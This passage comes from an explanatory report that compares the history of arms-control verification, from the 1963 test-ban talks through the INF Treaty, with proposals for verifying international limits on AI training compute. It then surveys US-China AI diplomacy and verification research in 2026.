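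A ban on research would therefore be easier to check while research still depends on people, because a secret project would need both scarce experts and chips, and inspectors could look for either. Once AI systems can do the work alone, Scher expects chips to be the only requirement left, and enforcing a ban would depend almost entirely on finding hidden data centres.

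## The record of arms control and the present positions of governments

Governments have been searching for each other's hidden weapons work for more than sixty years, and in several cases the facts later became public. The record leaves out violations that no one ever found, but it shows how long inspectors and intelligence agencies took to expose governments that were actively hiding something. No study has yet been able to measure this for AI verification.

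### The 1963 test-ban talks

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, writes in War on the Rocks that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

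Science could not settle how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed. Suppose seismologists could not explain 50 tremors a year, and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who visited three randomly chosen sites would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits would raise the chance to 55%. A supporter of the ban could still consider 28% a serious deterrent, and an opponent could consider even 55% far too low.

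The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections, and both countries carried out hundreds more tests underground.

Methods for estimating the size of underground tests improved slowly. In the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a later limit on test size. Much of the apparent excess arose because shock waves travel more strongly through the hard rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's site to improve the estimates. A verifier who misjudges how efficiently a data centre runs could similarly accuse an honest operator.

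### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union had helped sponsor it, but was already expanding a secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and many of its institutes also did legitimate medical work.

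The first strong sign came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Within a year, American intelligence suspected a leak, but some respected scientists found the official story plausible, and the argument continued for more than a decade.

In October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British teams visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied the programme existed and restricted what they could see. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

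This case suggests that whistleblowers may be much rarer than an AI treaty would need. If the programme averaged 30,000 staff over 15 years, it produced one well-informed defector per 450,000 years of employment. At that rate, a secret AI group of 20 people would have about a 0.01% chance of exposure over three years, compared with 45% in the earlier example. The true figure for a modern project probably lies between the two. Most Soviet staff could not travel freely or speak to foreigners, and many knew only about their own part of the work, but a government running a secret AI project could impose similar conditions.

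### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared. The agency had little power to search for anything else. During the 1980s, Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors were visiting. One of its methods used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that most specialists considered obsolete. Western intelligence agencies knew Iraq was interested in nuclear weapons but missed the calutrons.

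The machines came to light about nine years into the work, and only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told American officials about them. In June 1991, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

Inspectors in Iraq could go almost anywhere, but they still needed four years to expose its biological weapons. They learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected in August. Compute accounting also compares imports with plausible needs. The method worked in Iraq partly because the suppliers were foreign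 companies whose records Iraq did not control.

In 2003, the American and British governments made the opposite error, claiming that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented them. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections in under four months without finding an active programme, but the American-led coalition invaded anyway.

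The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991. Iraq had done much of this secretly and without full records, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. A country that scrapped AI chips without documenting it could face the same problem.

### Missile inspections under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the clearest success. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, agreeing to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. At first, each country could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year.

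American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the inspectors there measured shipments leaving the factory and X-rayed some of them.

Inspectors could visit only the sites that the treaty listed, so its success is little evidence that inspectors can find hidden ones. In 1990, East Germany disclosed that it had missiles of a banned type, which the Soviet Union had transferred before signing. A country could likewise move chips to an ally before signing an AI treaty.

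The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and American officials later said the tests had begun around 2008. Russia denied the charge, and the treaty ended in 2019.

| Case | What was hidden | What exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban talks, 1963 | Perhaps nothing, but underground tests could pass as earthquakes | Better seismology reduced the doubt | 33 years until a treaty banning all tests, which has not taken effect |
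| Soviet biological weapons | A programme with tens of thousands of staff | A senior defector, after an accident had raised suspicion | 14 years after the convention took effect |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Calutrons and other equipment | A defector and inspectors, after Iraq lost a war | About 9 years |
| Iraq's biological weapons | Production and weapons | Import records, inspectors and a defector | 4 years after intrusive inspections began |
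| Iraq, 2003 | No stockpiles, though others believed they existed | Inspectors, then the Iraq Survey Group | Doubts within 4 months, a firm answer 18 months after the invasion |
| INF Treaty, with inspections | Missiles moved to allies before signing | East Germany's own disclosure | About 2 years |
| INF Treaty, after inspections | A new cruise missile | American intelligence | About 6 years |

These times are alarmingly long compared with the 28 hours in which 10,000 hidden H100s could exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, though the comparison is a little unfair. A cheat would first need months or years to collect the chips and prepare a building, when verifiers could discover the project. But in most of these cases, even detection within a few years would have been an improvement.

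### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose for AI depend on people rather than equipment. People provided the decisive evidence in two of the cases above, but they also provided some of the worst misinformation.

Inspectors could check the Iraqi engineer's story because calutrons are huge and hard to move unnoticed. Curveball described laboratories that moved on lorries, so an empty site did not disprove his story. For AI, inspectors who arrived quickly could easily confirm a tip that a particular warehouse contains 1,000 H100s. A tip that a company had used a forbidden method during an approved training run would be much harder to confirm.

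Whistleblower protection can also help an honest country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests it partly so that employees can credibly confirm their employers' claims. But reassuring witnesses may have trouble convincing a suspicious government. In 1995, Kamel correctly told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, yet eight years later the US and British governments still believed otherwise.

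American law may soon give AI workers more protection. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports some signs of large majorities for such a law in Congress after the November 2026 elections, perhaps enough to override a presidential veto. The law would make American violations easier to expose, but a treaty would also need workers in China to believe that they and their families would be safe if they spoke out.

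Interviews have worked best when officials had not prepared the person answering. During the 1991 visits to Soviet institutes, a laboratory worker told a British inspector that the staff were working with smallpox, and senior officials then denied it. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, few scientists would speak to inspectors without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder present. AI inspectors would therefore want to speak to technicians early and without advance notice.

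Intelligence agencies have a mixed record. They suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk early and eventually found Russia's cruise missile, but they missed Iraq's calutrons in the 1980s and were badly wrong about its weapons in 2003. Even a correct finding can take years to persuade other governments, because the agency can't reveal its sources. NATO did not formally declare that Russia had broken the INF Treaty until December 2018, more than four years after the first American accusation.

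### How far the comparison with AI holds

Enriching uranium releases microscopic particles that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab years later, and a laboratory can measure how highly enriched they are. The IAEA made this a routine method after its failure in Iraq. A chip keeps no comparable evidence of past calculations once its owner has wiped the memory, so inspectors cannot tell from the chip whether it trained a forbidden model or forecast the weather.

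Nuclear limits also go out of date more slowly than limits on AI computing. For decades, the IAEA has used 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount that could make a bomb. One estimate suggests that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has fallen sixfold a year. At that rate, the uranium requirement would have dropped below one kilogram in two years.

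AI is more like biology than like missiles, in that its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. That partly explains why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, although disputes over trade secrets, defence research and export controls also contributed. A large enough data centre is as conspicuous as a silo, but its use is as ambiguous as a fermenter's.

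Advanced chips, like missiles, come from very few factories. Inspectors at the plants that package AI chips could count what leaves, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. But the INF Treaty banned an entire class of missile, so a single one anywhere was proof of a violation. An AI treaty would allow millions of chips to stay in use, and inspectors would have to track each one and find out what it computed.

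The historical cases therefore support monitoring factories more strongly than searching for old chips or judging workloads. They also suggest that inspectors need the right to visit undeclared sites, since Iraq hid its work from inspectors who lacked that right.

### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the inspection access that shows whether a rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war.

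Daley argues that AI makes this problem worse, because better analysis extracts more secrets from the same data. Suppose a data centre sends regular reports confirming only that its chips stayed within the rules. The timing of the reports could show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and gaps could show how often the chips fail. An analyst could combine this with satellite images and hiring records to estimate when a new model will be ready. The inspected government also has to consider what better software might let its rival learn from stored data in ten years.

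Limits on access can start a cycle. They leave doubts that a treaty's opponents use to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying, so a better sensor can make an agreement harder to reach.

Even the INF Treaty had a dispute over inspection equipment. In March 1990, Soviet officials let missiles leave Votkinsk without the X-ray examination the Americans wanted, because the two sides disagreed about how the machine should operate and what it might reveal. They settled the dispute within months.

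One reply is that confidential checking can remove much of the conflict. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. Cankaya's tap-based design shares this aim with the nuclear inspectors' pass-or-fail instruments, and would leave the verifier with little data to analyse later.

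The reply is convincing for the most valuable commercial secrets at a declared data centre, if engineers can make the methods fast and secure enough. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a proof leaks, but notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in only six narrow tasks, none of which covers verifying a whole treaty against a hostile state. Cryptography also can't hide the inside of a suspected military site from inspectors walking through it. Confidential checking therefore helps least in the search for hidden data centres, where the technical evidence is also weakest.

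Daley proposes that rivals test monitoring methods together before they negotiate limits. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, and the 1996 test-ban treaty adopted much of its work. The group's work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are not negotiating limits on AI. China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced further talks on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are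 nearly identical except for the name of the talks. Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither the talks nor the channel includes verification or enforcement. It compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary and aimed to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987. President Obama used the link in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. These measures are easier to agree on than limits but easier to abandon.

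The incident channel is hampered because neither government reliably learns about incidents from its own companies. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that no American federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents. The main American testing body has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China has broader powers over its companies but divides them among several agencies, and many of its best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a model. The same gaps would matter in a treaty, since a government cannot accurately declare work it does not know about.

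Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Checking would be difficult because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation leaves the same record whether or not he thought about it.

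BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the accounts from Reuters and Chinese state media do not mention one. The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Statements from both governments also cast doubt on whether a stronger agreement is close. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argues that American companies need to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But his government objected to the American rule on remote access to chips, issued three days before the meeting. China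 already distrusts American systems for tracking chips, so each new restriction could make it harder to agree on a shared register.

### Proposals to build the technology first

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 12 American, Chinese and other researchers. Such joint work is unusual, because most proposals in the field come from one side. The paper examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into specific, checkable claims, and discusses three approaches that could be used together, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

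The paper cautions that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. It also calls for the two countries to develop verification methods in a way that both can trust. A government may reject a sound method if its rival designed it alone. The researchers who wrote the paper do not speak for their governments, so it shows that researchers can agree on an agenda but not that officials will adopt it.

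The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the government to fund verification technology now. Its proposals, published in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also ask companies to resume publishing information about their training compute, data and model designs. The institute argues that leading companies in both countries already understand most of these industry-wide figures, so publishing them would probably not change the balance between the two. If that is right, governments could share some of the information a verifier needs without giving up much advantage.

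AI companies have also shown some support. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Amodo, which builds such tools and would benefit from the funding.

### Whether verification is ready for negotiation

The most detailed optimistic assessment is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and researchers at many other institutions. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic assumptions, and that some agreements could rely on existing hardware. Checking rules for AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier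 (Part II)* that governments can limit the development of leading models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to apply arms control, which counts and caps weapons, to AI, which it regards as a general-purpose technology. In its view, the competition is over industrial resources such as chips, factories, skilled people and energy, which arms control was never meant to manage. This objection is strong against a ban on AI in general, but weaker against a limit on very large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips in known kinds of buildings.

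Political obstacles may be greater than technical ones. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations now allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep competing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

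American reluctance could be just as difficult to overcome. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to slow down safely, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Perfect monitoring would not help if one side feared losing its lead more than it feared the other side's cheating.

Some less ambitious proposals do not require verification. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. If that is correct, the United States could slow its own companies somewhat without quickly losing its lead or needing to verify anything in China. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel", which he describes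 as modest and pragmatic. Under this approach, each country could improve the safety of its own models without first agreeing to inspections, although neither could be sure how much the other was doing.
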